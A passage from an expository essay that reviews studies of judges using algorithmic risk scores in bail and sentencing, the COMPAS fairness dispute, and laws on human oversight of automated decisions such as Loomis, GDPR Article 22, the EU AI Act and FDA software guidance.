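The rate of misconduct, meaning a missed hearing or a new arrest, was 2.4 percentage points higher among the defendants judges released than it would have been under the algorithm. This is a substantial difference, since the average rate was about 16%. Angelova and colleagues report in the abstract of their *Review of Economic Studies* paper that an estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better.

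About 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The study estimates that 14.7% of defendants would have committed misconduct if the court had released everyone, compared with 15.9% of those it actually released. If these figures are exact, the people judges detained were safer on average than the people they released. But the margin of error is about two points either way, so the detained group may have been somewhat riskier. Releasing everyone would have raised the number of defendants who committed misconduct from about 13.2 to 14.7 per 100 arrested, because more people would have been free.

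The result depends heavily on the second step. If the researchers had not used the random assignment of judges, the records would have been compatible with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm. But many judges released nearly all low-scoring defendants, so the researchers did not have to extend their lines far. When they extended them only as far as the most lenient judge, and considered both the best and worst cases for everyone else, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

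Judges might also have cared more about preventing violence than about missed hearings. The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent crime or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

### What the better judges used

The differences between judges were not just luck. Judges predicted from the first half of the data to be one percentage point worse than the algorithm were, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second half.

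The better and worse judges overrode the tool about equally often, and did so for defendants who looked similar on the facts the tool used, so a court could not identify its best judges by counting overrides. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

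The better judges more often required treatment or counselling, while the weaker judges more often set money bail. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while free before trial. In the terms used earlier, the better judges used U, the information missing from the model's data, while the weaker judges mostly added noise.

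These comparisons use a looser definition of a good judge than the 10% figure does. They count a judge as better than the algorithm unless the data give at least a 90% probability that the judge did worse. Some of the "better" judges may therefore have done worse than the algorithm. The survey also records what judges said they considered, which may differ from what influenced them.

Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely than other judges to be in the better group. Experience, gender, race and political affiliation did not significantly predict which group a judge was in.

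### Why the two studies disagree

The judge in Dane County did better than the tool, at least on false positives, while most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than theirs. One likely reason is the release rate. In the Dane County cases without the score, the tool recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants and the judge imposed it on 25%. A tool that recommends bail more often will usually produce more false positives, even if it ranks defendants well by risk. An invented court shows how large this effect can be. It has 100 defendants, 25 of whom would commit a crime if released without bail.

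| Who decides | Cash bail | False positives | False negatives | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Tool at its own cutoff | 37 | 23 | 11 | 34 |
| Tool at the judge's rate | 25 | 14 | 14 | 28 |

Ben-Michael and colleagues in effect compared the first two rows and found that the judge did better, while Angelova and colleagues compared the first row with the third and found that the tool did better. Both findings can be true of the same judge and tool because they come from different comparisons. In the 2018 bail simulation, the model also did better than judges with the same number of people detained.

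The studies also measured errors differently. Angelova and colleagues measured misconduct among released defendants and did not directly count people whom judges detained unnecessarily. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted both kinds of error. This difference matters only when release rates differ. If the number released is fixed, releasing one fewer defendant who would commit misconduct means releasing one more who would not, so both errors fall together.

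The tools probably differed in quality too. The mid-Atlantic city built its tool from local cases and updated it several times, and its scores predicted misconduct almost as well as a machine-learning model. The Public Safety Assessment uses the same scoring everywhere, and the final report suggests that it worked poorly in Dane County. The assessment might have done worse than the judge there even at the same release rate.

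Dane County's judge may also have known more about each defendant. The judge had the police account and sometimes heard from both lawyers. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. Prosecutors almost never attended, and these judges had little chance to learn anything beyond the report.

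The number of judges also matters. Ben-Michael and colleagues treat the Dane County decisions as those of a single judge. If one judge in ten can beat a good algorithm, that judge might happen to be the one studied. The mid-Atlantic study is better evidence about judges in general, while the Dane County trial is better evidence about what happens when a court starts showing judges a score. Neither study supports letting every judge override the score freely or replacing every judge with whatever tool the court has bought.

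### A new recommendation for an old score

Judges in both places moved towards the recommendation even though they often rejected it. In the mid-Atlantic city, release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changed from release to detention. Judges might follow a recommendation because they learn something about the defendant's risk from it, or for reasons unrelated to risk. Courts often introduce scores and recommendations together, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

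Kentucky gave judges defendants' risk levels before it added recommendations based on them. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a June 2011 state law that recommended no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. The law did not change how the state calculated risk levels. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, reports that just before the law, 90% of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but judges released only 32% of that group without money bail.

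Scores from 6 to 13 counted as moderate risk and scores from 14 to 24 as high risk. For example, a defendant with a pending case (7 points), no settled local address (2), a missed court date (2) and a previous misdemeanour conviction (2) scored 13. Once the law was in force, the recommendation for that defendant was not to require money bail. A previous felony conviction would have added one point, making the defendant high-risk, and the judge would have received no recommendation.

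Albright compared how bail decisions changed on each side of this cutoff. Lenient decisions rose by about 40% for defendants just below it, relative to those just above it. Across all low- and moderate-risk cases, the increase was about 50%.

But the law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which some may previously have ignored. To allow for this, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not. Albright compared the jump in bail decisions at that line before and after the law, and the results suggested that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. Albright concluded that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the line between moderate and high risk. If judges had been lenient in 30 of every 100 such cases, that would mean 9 to 12 more lenient decisions.

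Another check was limited to people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges could see that these people were low-risk without being told, but lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points. New information about risk can't easily explain that increase.

### Who gets the blame

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation shields judges from blame. Only mistaken releases are visible, so a judge who worries about blame has a reason to be harsher than the risk alone justifies. After the law took effect, a judge who released someone without money bail was following the legislature's advice, so the legislature would share the blame if the release proved to be a mistake.

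The threshold formula shows how this could change a decision without changing the prediction. Suppose a judge treats releasing someone who reoffends as four times as bad as jailing someone who wouldn't, partly because the judge would be blamed. The judge then detains anyone with a risk above 20%. If sharing the blame makes the release only twice as bad, the threshold rises to 33%, and the judge releases a defendant with a 25% risk who would have been detained before.

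*Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (techyes, 2024) is an online account of interviews with judges by a researcher named Esthappan. It reports that judges were keenly aware of how a decision would reflect on them, and that this strongly affected whether they trusted risk scores. Some also used the scores to save time in short hearings.

But the Kentucky data do not show why judges followed the recommendation. They may have taken it as guidance on what legislators intended, because it came from the legislature. It may also have persuaded them that money bail was unnecessary for moderate-risk defendants, or given busy judges an easy default. Albright describes the results only as consistent with the blame explanation. A stronger test would vary how publicly a court reports whether the judge followed the recommendation. If blame is the reason, the recommendation should have more influence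 when the public can see whether the judge followed it.

If the explanation is right, a harsh recommendation should have the opposite effect. A judge who releases someone despite a recommendation to detain would face more blame than if there had been no recommendation, so judges might detain people they would otherwise have released. The shift towards cash bail for high-scoring defendants in Dane County fits this account, although those judges also received new information about risk. Albright cites a study of American immigration detention in which release rates fell by half after the agency stopped recommending release. The agency changed its risk predictions at the same time, so the study cannot separate the two effects.

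## Sentencing with a risk score

Kentucky's recommendation affected where people waited for trial. Virginia puts a similar recommendation on the form judges use for felony sentencing, and it can make the difference between a year in prison and a year on probation.

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole, made prisoners serve at least 85% of their terms, and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, legislators asked for a way to identify the 25% of drug and property offenders bound for jail or prison who were least likely to reoffend, so that they could be punished in some other way. According to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), the first trials of the resulting tool began in 1997, and it launched statewide in July 2002.

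The main evidence on its effects comes from Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in an earlier version of the paper, describe how the tool works. The commission studied 1,500 nonviolent offenders to see which facts predicted a new felony conviction within three years. It gave points for the type of offence, criminal record, age, sex, employment and marital status. The score then enters the sentencing process in four steps:

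1. After a conviction, a prosecutor or probation officer fills in the guidelines worksheets, which produce a recommended range for the sentence.
2. If the range calls for jail or prison, the crime is a drug, larceny or fraud offence, and the offender has no violent convictions, they fill in the risk worksheet as well.
3. If the points fall below the cutoff, they tick a box on the cover sheet labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment".
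4. The judge chooses the sentence. For someone facing more than 12 months in prison, the alternative can be probation or a shorter term in jail. For someone facing jail, it is probation or another punishment in the community.

The judge can look up the points but gets no probability of reoffending. Judges must give written reasons for going outside the guidelines, but not for rejecting the tool's recommendation of an alternative sentence, because both the original range and the alternative count as following the guidelines. The official compliance rate therefore overstates how often judges follow the tool's recommendations. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission reports that judges followed the guidelines in 88% of the 4,225 cases with a risk score in fiscal 2025, but they gave an alternative to only 49% of the people whom the tool recommended for one. About a third of those alternatives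 involved jail instead of prison.

### What the tick changed

People who score just above and just below the cutoff are nearly identical, so a sudden difference in their sentences must come from the recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac found that people just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and that their sentences were about 23% longer. Their *Online Appendix* (2023) puts the difference in length at about 1.75 months. Judges therefore paid attention to the recommendation, but followed it in only 44% of cases. In a policy brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the strictest judges diverted about 20% of low-risk offenders and the most lenient almost 70%.

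Prosecutors in Virginia also help decide sentences. About 90% of the state's felony cases end in guilty pleas, and prosecutors, who can see the risk score while they negotiate, often agree on the sentence with the defense in advance.

Stevenson and Doleac estimated the tool's overall effect by comparing how sentences changed after July 2002 in eligible cases and in cases that were never eligible. Anything else that made all Virginia sentences harsher in those years would affect both groups and cancel out. The table gives results from the appendix, with 95% intervals calculated from the margins of error reported there.

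| Outcome for eligible offenders | Before the tool | Estimated change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to jail or prison | 79% | +1.0 points | −0.7 to +2.7 |
| New felony conviction within three years | 19% | +0.8 points | −0.2 to +1.8 |

The reform's supporters had hoped both figures would fall, but these intervals include only very small decreases in either. The 2019 version reported a small but statistically significant rise in reoffending. The published version reports only that there was no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration, which fits the table better.

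One possible reason is that the score is weak. Its AUC is 0.58, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. But Stevenson and Doleac built a machine-learning model with much more information about each offender, and it reached only 0.59. The tool scores only people convicted of fairly similar nonviolent crimes, and it is hard to tell which of them will reoffend. Another possibility is that jail makes people more likely to offend afterwards, which would cancel out the benefit of locking up those at highest risk. The comparison at the cutoff does not support this, since jail or prison reduced reoffending over periods of up to seven years, including the time people were locked up.

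Judges also had aims that conflicted with the score, most clearly when the offender was young. Being under 30 added 13 points, more than the 9 added for having been to jail or prison five or more times as an adult. But the appendix implies that offenders under 23 received sentences about a quarter shorter than those of older offenders with the same score and recommended sentence.

Following the tool strictly would therefore have helped some people and hurt others. In one simulation, every low-risk offender avoids jail and prison, and the share of eligible offenders locked up falls by 19 percentage points. In another, low-risk offenders bound for prison get a year in jail instead, and the share falls by 7 points. But the 2019 version estimates that full compliance would have raised the incarceration rate of people under 23 by 15 points relative to older offenders. The actual relative rise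 was 4 points, because judges spared many young people with high scores.

This reluctance may also explain some of the mistakes judges seemed to make in bail simulations. Jailing the people a model rates as riskiest means jailing many young people whom judges may release on purpose.

### Less jail for some and the same jail overall

A study by Yi-Jen Ho, a management researcher at Tulane University, seems to contradict these findings. The university's January 2024 press release, *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, describes an analysis of more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia. The recommendations made low-risk offenders more likely to avoid incarceration, by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. Jail terms for people with a recommendation were nearly a month shorter on average.

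Both findings can be true if judges became more lenient towards people with a tick and harsher towards people without one. A hypothetical group of 1,000 eligible offenders shows how.

| Offenders | Number | Locked up before the tool | Locked up with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a tick | 400 | 280 (70%) | 240 (60%) |
| Without a tick | 600 | 520 (87%) | 560 (93%) |
| All | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 800 (80%) |

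A researcher who studied the first row would find that the tool kept 40 people out of jail, while one who studied the last row would find no change. Ho's main results concern low-risk offenders, whereas Stevenson and Doleac's net effect covers everyone eligible for a score.

Stevenson and Doleac estimate that after the risk score was introduced, sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of offenders with the lowest predicted risk and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest. The legislature had intended the score only to reduce punishment, but judges seem to have taken the lack of a recommendation for leniency as a warning.

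Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders also had an unintended effect. It can only make the guidelines harsher, by raising the top of the recommended range by 50%, 100% or 300% for people with high scores. Yet after its launch in 2001, the share of people convicted of rape who went to jail or prison fell by about five percentage points, and their sentences became about 24% shorter. Several judges told the researchers that a low score gave them some protection if they were lenient and the offender committed another crime. This explanation agrees with Albright's for the bail results in Kentucky, but it is tentative because sex offenders made up just 3% of the cases and the researchers did not test it.

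Ho also concluded that following the tool's advice reduces reoffending. About 14% of offenders reoffended when judges accepted a recommendation for an alternative, compared with 26% when judges rejected it and locked the person up. But judges may have refused probation to people who seemed more dangerous than their scores indicated, and been right about many of them, in which case the gap would be evidence in favour of their overrides. Jail could instead have caused some of the extra crime, although Stevenson and Doleac found the opposite for people near the cutoff.

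The two studies agree more closely about race. Ho found that judges were less willing to accept the recommendation for Black offenders, who were 6% less likely than similar white offenders to get probation and received jail terms about a month longer. The other study's appendix implies that Black offenders got sentences about 15% longer than others with the same score and recommended sentence. Among offenders who came before the same judge, the gap was about 12%.

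Judges were already giving Black offenders longer sentences before they began using the tool, so these gaps do not show that it made sentencing less equal. Stevenson and Doleac found no significant change in the racial gap statewide, though they could not rule out an increase of up to 12% in Black offenders' sentences relative to white offenders'. The gap did grow in the courts where the tick had the most influence.

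The score also favoured white offenders. Among people facing prison with the same recommended sentence, white offenders were 11 percentage points more likely to be recommended for an alternative to prison. Past incarceration and employment explained more of the racial gap in scores than any other factors. Virginia later removed employment and marital status from the tool, and Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that this changed racial disparities.

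### Why judges set the score aside

Use of the tool has remained low. In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan (2020) found that Virginia's judges gave an alternative sentence to 42% of the people it rated low risk in 2016. In their survey of the state's judges, a strong majority thought that sentencing should take the risk of reoffending into account, but a sizeable minority were very uncomfortable with using a score to do it. One judge paid little attention to the worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics." Judges had received almost no training on the tool, and some did not fully realise that it was available.

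A strong majority of the judges also said that their area lacked adequate alternatives to prison. A judge may agree that a man with a drug addiction is low-risk but have no treatment programme to send him to. Research cited by Stevenson and Doleac suggests that judges divert more people where such programmes exist. The shortage can't be the whole explanation, since diversion rates were also low in many of Virginia's most populous counties, according to the 2018 brief.

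Pennsylvania's judges almost completely ignored the state's sentencing risk tool. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five counties about the tool, which the state introduced in July 2020. Only two consulted it regularly, and neither could remember a case in which it had made a difference. Pruss had approached 86 judges, and those who agreed to talk were probably more interested in risk scores than most. The state sentencing commission's data also showed no change in the decisions the tool was supposed to influence.

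Much of the trouble came from what judges saw. The tool adds up points for age, sex, criminal record and type of offence to give a total from 0 to 18, but judges do not see the total. If the risk is low or high, the sentencing form shows the words "Additional Information", a recommendation to order a report on the offender's background. If the risk is in between, the form shows "NA". A first offender in his fifties and a 20-year-old with several convictions could therefore get the same label, and the judge would not know which of them was rated high risk.

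The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019) was the fifth proposal in four years. Earlier designs had shown judges the risk score and how it compared with other people's. Between 2017 and 2019 the commission received more than 100 public statements, nearly all opposed, and it removed the most disputed parts one by one. Opponents kept a crude score from being shown to judges, but the state still introduced a tool that gave judges almost no information.

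The advice also had little appeal for judges. Nearly half of them found background reports unhelpful, because in many counties the reports contained only what a judge could learn by talking to the offender. A report can take 60 days or longer, so ordering one for a low-risk person in custody might keep them in jail longer than the crime deserved. Some judges did not know where on the form the recommendation appeared, and one phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check that the tool existed.

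Pruss concludes that these practical failures matter more than a general distrust of algorithms. Most of the judges wanted more data, and several wanted to know how different sentences affect reoffending, which a risk score does not estimate. A few strongly supported other risk tools. The interviews are therefore good evidence that judges will ignore advice they can't use, but little evidence of how judges would respond to a clear and accurate probability.

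### When the forecast is right but the sentence is wrong

Roughly half of Pruss's judges objected that a score leaves out the offender's humanity. One complained that "cookie cutter justice doesn't work". Several moral arguments underlie that complaint, and they would apply even if the score were accurate.

The first objection is about desert, or what someone deserves for what they did. On this view, a sentence expresses blame, so it should depend on how serious the crime was and how responsible the offender was for it. Suppose two men with the same record steal the same amount, but the married man with a job gets probation and the single, unemployed man goes to jail. The second man's crime was no worse, so he has in effect lost his freedom for being single and out of work. Virginia's original risk score could produce this difference.

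Youth makes the conflict sharper because it can be a reason for both a lighter sentence and a heavier one. A 20-year-old may steal on impulse, partly because he is immature. His immaturity makes him less to blame, which is a reason for a lighter sentence. It also makes him more likely to steal again, which is a reason for a heavier one if the judge sentences by risk score. Better data would not resolve this, because even complete certainty that young offenders are riskier would not show that they deserve more punishment. Leaving age out of the score would avoid the problem but make the forecast worse, because age is one of the best predictors of crime.

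Some also object that using a risk score to set a sentence punishes someone for what similar people do. If 30 of 100 people with the same score will reoffend, adding a year to all their sentences gives an extra year to 70 people who would have committed no further crime. The other 30 have not reoffended yet and might still decide not to. Eric Holder, then the US attorney general, warned in 2014 that using group data to judge individuals could "result in fundamental unfairness". This objection goes further than Gordon Allport's earlier complaint that we can learn nothing about a particular person from group rates, because a judge can accept that an offender's risk really is 30% and still deny that it is a reason to punish him more.

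Defenders of scores reply that judges already make forecasts, but less openly. Most judges in Garrett and Monahan's survey thought that risk should count. The judges Pruss interviewed considered whether offenders were becoming more violent, whether they used drugs and whether they had a job. All three are predictors, and critics want employment removed from the scores. A defence lawyer cannot see how much a lost job counted against the client in a judge's unstated forecast, but if a published table includes employment, the lawyer can object to it and the state can remove it, as Virginia did.

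I find no good answer to this reply if the proposal is simply to ban scores and leave everything else alone.

Without a risk score, judges would still make predictions about offenders, and nobody could check how. But that does not show that prediction belongs in sentencing, and showing judges a score may lead them to give risk more weight than before. Stevenson and Doleac cite an experiment in which practising judges sentenced offenders in written cases. Risk information widened the gap between the sentences of richer and poorer offenders, possibly because it reminded judges of stereotypes about poor people.

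American courts have mostly allowed risk scores at sentencing, as in the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis*. Many states have looked for a compromise, and *Assessing Risk*, an article in the journal *Judicature*, describes the usual one, limiting retributivism. What the offender deserves sets the outer limits of the sentence, and the judge may consider risk within them. If a theft deserves between six and 12 months, a high-risk thief might get 12 and a low-risk thief six, but the judge could not impose 18 months, however high the risk.

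In a stricter version, the judge first decides what the crime deserves, say 12 months, and can then use the score only to shorten that sentence. Nobody serves extra time for a predicted crime. The single, unemployed thief can still complain that the married one got a reduction he could not get, but his own sentence is no longer than he deserves. People who think it is acceptable to show mercy unequally will find his complaint much weaker than before.

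Virginia's risk tool for nonviolent offenders was supposed only to reduce sentences, yet sentences rose for people with high predicted risk. A state that wants only reductions should compare the sentences of people the tool doesn't recommend for an alternative to jail with what similar people received before the reform. It could also require judges to give written reasons when they jail someone the tool did recommend for an alternative. That would give the recommendation more force while leaving the final decision to the judge.

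### The COMPAS dispute

Even people who accept prediction in sentencing disagree about what it means for a score to treat racial groups equally. The best-known dispute began in 2016, when ProPublica published its analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. The table shows ProPublica's figures for reoffending of any kind within two years. "Flagged" means COMPAS rated the person medium or high risk.

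| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the second and third rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been flagged, while white defendants who did reoffend were more likely than black ones not to have been flagged. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, pointed to the last row. Flagged defendants had roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever their race, so a judge who relied on the flag would not be misled about either group.

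Both sides' figures were correct. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score can't satisfy both standards. The table below shows an invented score with only two levels, applied to 100 people in each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score: reoffend / do not | 36 / 24 | 12 / 8 |
| Low score: reoffend / do not | 4 / 36 | 8 / 72 |
| Total who reoffend | 40 | 20 |
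| False positive rate | 24 of 60 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| False negative rate | 4 of 40 (10%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

The score is equally well calibrated in Groups A and B. In both groups, a person with a high score has a 60% chance of reoffending and a person with a low score has a 10% chance. But Group A has three times as many people with high scores, including more who will not reoffend. A person who will not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to get a high score in Group A as in Group B.

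If the designers now give Group B the same error rates as Group A, the score must flag 18 of the 20 people in Group B who reoffend (90%) and 32 of the 80 who do not (40%). Of the 50 people flagged in Group B, 36% reoffend, compared with 60% in Group A. Among those with low scores, 4% reoffend in Group B and 10% in Group A. With equal error rates, the same score no longer indicates the same risk in both groups.

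The general reason follows from the rule for multiplying odds. For people with a high score,

odds of reoffending = base odds × (1 − false negative rate) / false positive rate

If both groups have the same error rates, a high score multiplies their odds of reoffending by the same factor, here 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25. Group A starts from odds of 40 to 60 and Group B from 20 to 80, so their final odds must differ. The same argument applies to low scores, where the factor is the false negative rate divided by one minus the false positive rate. The conflict disappears only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the score makes no errors. Alexandra Chouldechova proved a version of this result in 2016, as did Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan.

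In Broward County, giving Black defendants the same error rates as white defendants would have meant that about 70% of flagged Black defendants reoffended, compared with 59% of flagged white defendants. A judge who treated all flagged defendants alike would then have been stricter with white defendants, relative to their risk, than with Black defendants.

Which standard matters more depends partly on what the score is for. A judge who wants to know an offender's risk needs a calibrated score. Someone who would never have reoffended has more reason to care about the false positive rate, because it is the chance of being penalized for a crime that would not have happened. In a system like Virginia's, the penalty is losing a chance of probation. A state could equalize the false positive rates by setting a different cutoff for each racial group, but it would then treat two people with the same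 risk differently because of their race.

Ignoring a group difference can also be unfair. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research showing that a score may overstate women's risk if it ignores sex, because women reoffend less often than men with the same record.

Calibration has a further weakness because courts record arrests and convictions instead of crimes. Suppose 40 of 100 people in each of two neighbourhoods commit a new offence, and the police catch 30 in one and 20 in the other. A score calibrated to arrests will rate the first neighbourhood as riskier, although people in both reoffend at the same rate. Testing the score against arrest records would not reveal the mistake. Pennsylvania's commission switched from predicting arrests to predicting convictions partly for this reason, but the switch helps only insofar as courts clear people the police should not have arrested. It does not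 account for offenders the police never caught.

By the same arithmetic, a judge who sorts offenders into safe and dangerous without a score can't meet both standards either if the judge makes mistakes and the groups reoffend at different rates. Researchers could measure the conflict in COMPAS because every prediction was recorded, whereas judges who forecast in their heads leave no such record.

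## What the law asks of the human decider

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on whether judges could use risk scores like those from COMPAS at sentencing. The ruling came in July, less than two months after ProPublica published its analysis of COMPAS. Loomis had denied taking part in a drive-by shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high-risk. The trial judge mentioned the rating and sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision. Loomis argued on appeal that he could not challenge a formula the developer kept secret, that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence, and that the score took his sex into account.

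The court upheld the sentence and let judges keep using COMPAS, within limits. A judge may consider the score in deciding whether a low-risk offender can safely stay out of prison and in setting the terms of probation. The score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must give other reasons that would support the sentence without it. Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* quotes Justice Ann Walsh Bradley, who called risk tools "a poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence.

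These limits are hard to apply together. If a low score can keep one thief out of prison, another thief with the same record may go to prison because of a high score. Something like this happened in Virginia, where sentences rose for people the tool did not recommend for leniency.

### Warnings on the score

The court also required any background report that includes a COMPAS score to warn the judge that:

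- the company has refused to disclose how it weighs the factors;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had validated it on Wisconsin's population;
- some studies had questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- officials must keep monitoring and adjusting such tools as populations change.

The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, *State v. Loomis* (2017), argues that the warnings are unlikely to make judges more sceptical, partly because they leave out how serious the criticisms are. A judge who reads that "some studies" have raised questions cannot tell whether to give the score slightly less weight or ignore it.

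*Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested the warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience, using fifty past cases whose outcomes the researchers knew. The warnings changed participants' confidence and their estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend, but not their bail decisions. Participants also got no better at identifying which defendants reoffended within two years. Plainer wording made essentially no difference, even with a note that the machine's predictions were not very accurate.

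A warning that lowers someone's risk estimate from 70% to 60% doesn't change their decision if they detain every defendant above 40%. A general warning also applies equally to every score, so it cannot help a reader identify the wrong ones. The participants were not judges and were deciding on bail, so judges at sentencing might respond differently. Still, the experiment gives no reason to think that the warnings protect defendants from bad scores.

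### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right against decisions that no human has really made. It covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. They are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, legislation authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person must also be able to get a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. The conditions are stricter for decisions based on health data, which need explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

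Under guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, a human's involvement counts only if the person considers the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. This makes it harder for an organisation to evade the word "solely" by paying someone to approve every output.

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a probability and that the bank made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that otherwise nobody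 would owe the woman an explanation, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing.

The judgment was about credit, but its reasoning could apply to a hospital that buys scores from an outside company. If the hospital's doctors almost always follow the score, the company may legally have made the decision, even if the doctors sign it.

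The Court did not set a percentage, and how often people follow a score is a poor measure of how much they rely on it. Suppose a model and a doctor, working separately, would agree on 95 of 100 patients. A doctor who thinks hard about every patient would follow the model at least 95 times, and one who approves everything would follow it 100 times. Their decisions could differ only for the other five patients. To prove that its doctors decide for themselves, a hospital would need records of what they thought before they saw the score.

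Article 22 does not apply when police and criminal courts process data to deal with crime. A separate directive from 2016 covers that processing and similarly bans purely automated decisions that harm a person, unless a law permits them and provides safeguards. The GDPR may also change, because a wider package that includes amendments to it was still awaiting final approval in July 2026, according to the law firm Garrigues' note *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*.

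### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. Under Article 26, the hospital or court that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

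High-risk systems include tools that help judges apply the law to facts, many tools that police use to assess the risk of reoffending, and systems that triage emergency patients. As passed in 2024, the Act also covered most diagnostic software that needs outside approval as a medical device. Simple points tables may fall outside the Act's definition of an AI system. Since February 2025, the Act has banned predictions of crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, but it permits tools that support a human's assessment of facts linked to a crime.

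The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending regulation postponed them when it took effect on 27 July. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The duties will therefore not apply to a court's risk tool for another year, and probably longer for a diagnostic device.

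When the duties apply, a hospital could comply with much of Article 14 and its clinicians could still make poor decisions. The article focuses on people trusting a system too much, but in several of the medical experiments, rejecting good advice hurt clinicians' decisions more than accepting bad advice did. The article also includes no test of whether overseers catch the system's errors. A hospital could easily document a training course on automation bias, but the Loomis experiment suggests that telling people about a machine's weaknesses may not improve their decisions.

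### Time to disagree

American law on medical software turns on whether a doctor can check the advice. In 2016 Congress excluded some software from the definition of a medical device, which exempts it from the rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued in January, explains how the agency interprets the four conditions:

1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
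2. It works with medical information of the kind that clinicians discuss, such as symptoms and single test results.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without directing or replacing it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its advice independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the advice.

Software that fails any of these conditions is a device, and its maker may need the FDA's clearance or approval before selling it. For the fourth condition, the agency recommends that makers describe in plain language the patients the software is for, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. It also recommends that the software flag anything missing from the patient's record.

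Software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth condition. The FDA reasons that a professional making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for the advice, and that automation bias grows when people are in a hurry. A program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can therefore avoid regulation, but the same program is a device if it predicts trouble within 24 hours. The agency's list of devices includes software that analyses a patient's record to detect sepsis or stroke and alerts staff, a description that fits sepsis alerts like Epic's.

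This is a sensible place to draw the line. When a patient's blood pressure is collapsing, the doctor has to act before checking the model, so somebody must have checked it beforehand. The hospitals that installed the first Epic model before outsiders had tested it thoroughly relied on doctors to catch its mistakes at the bedside, where the FDA expects doctors to be least able to catch them.

The distinction is not clear, however. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, points out that the FDA still has not defined "time critical". An alert may give a ward three hours' warning, but a nurse with 12 patients might have two minutes to consider it. The guidance is also not legally binding.

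The FDA's approach also depends on the idea that a doctor who can see the basis for advice will use it to spot mistakes. But in Xu and colleagues' skin cancer experiment, written explanations made wrong predictions more persuasive, at least to the public, so a program could meet the fourth condition and still mislead its users.

### Prescriptions that no doctor has approved

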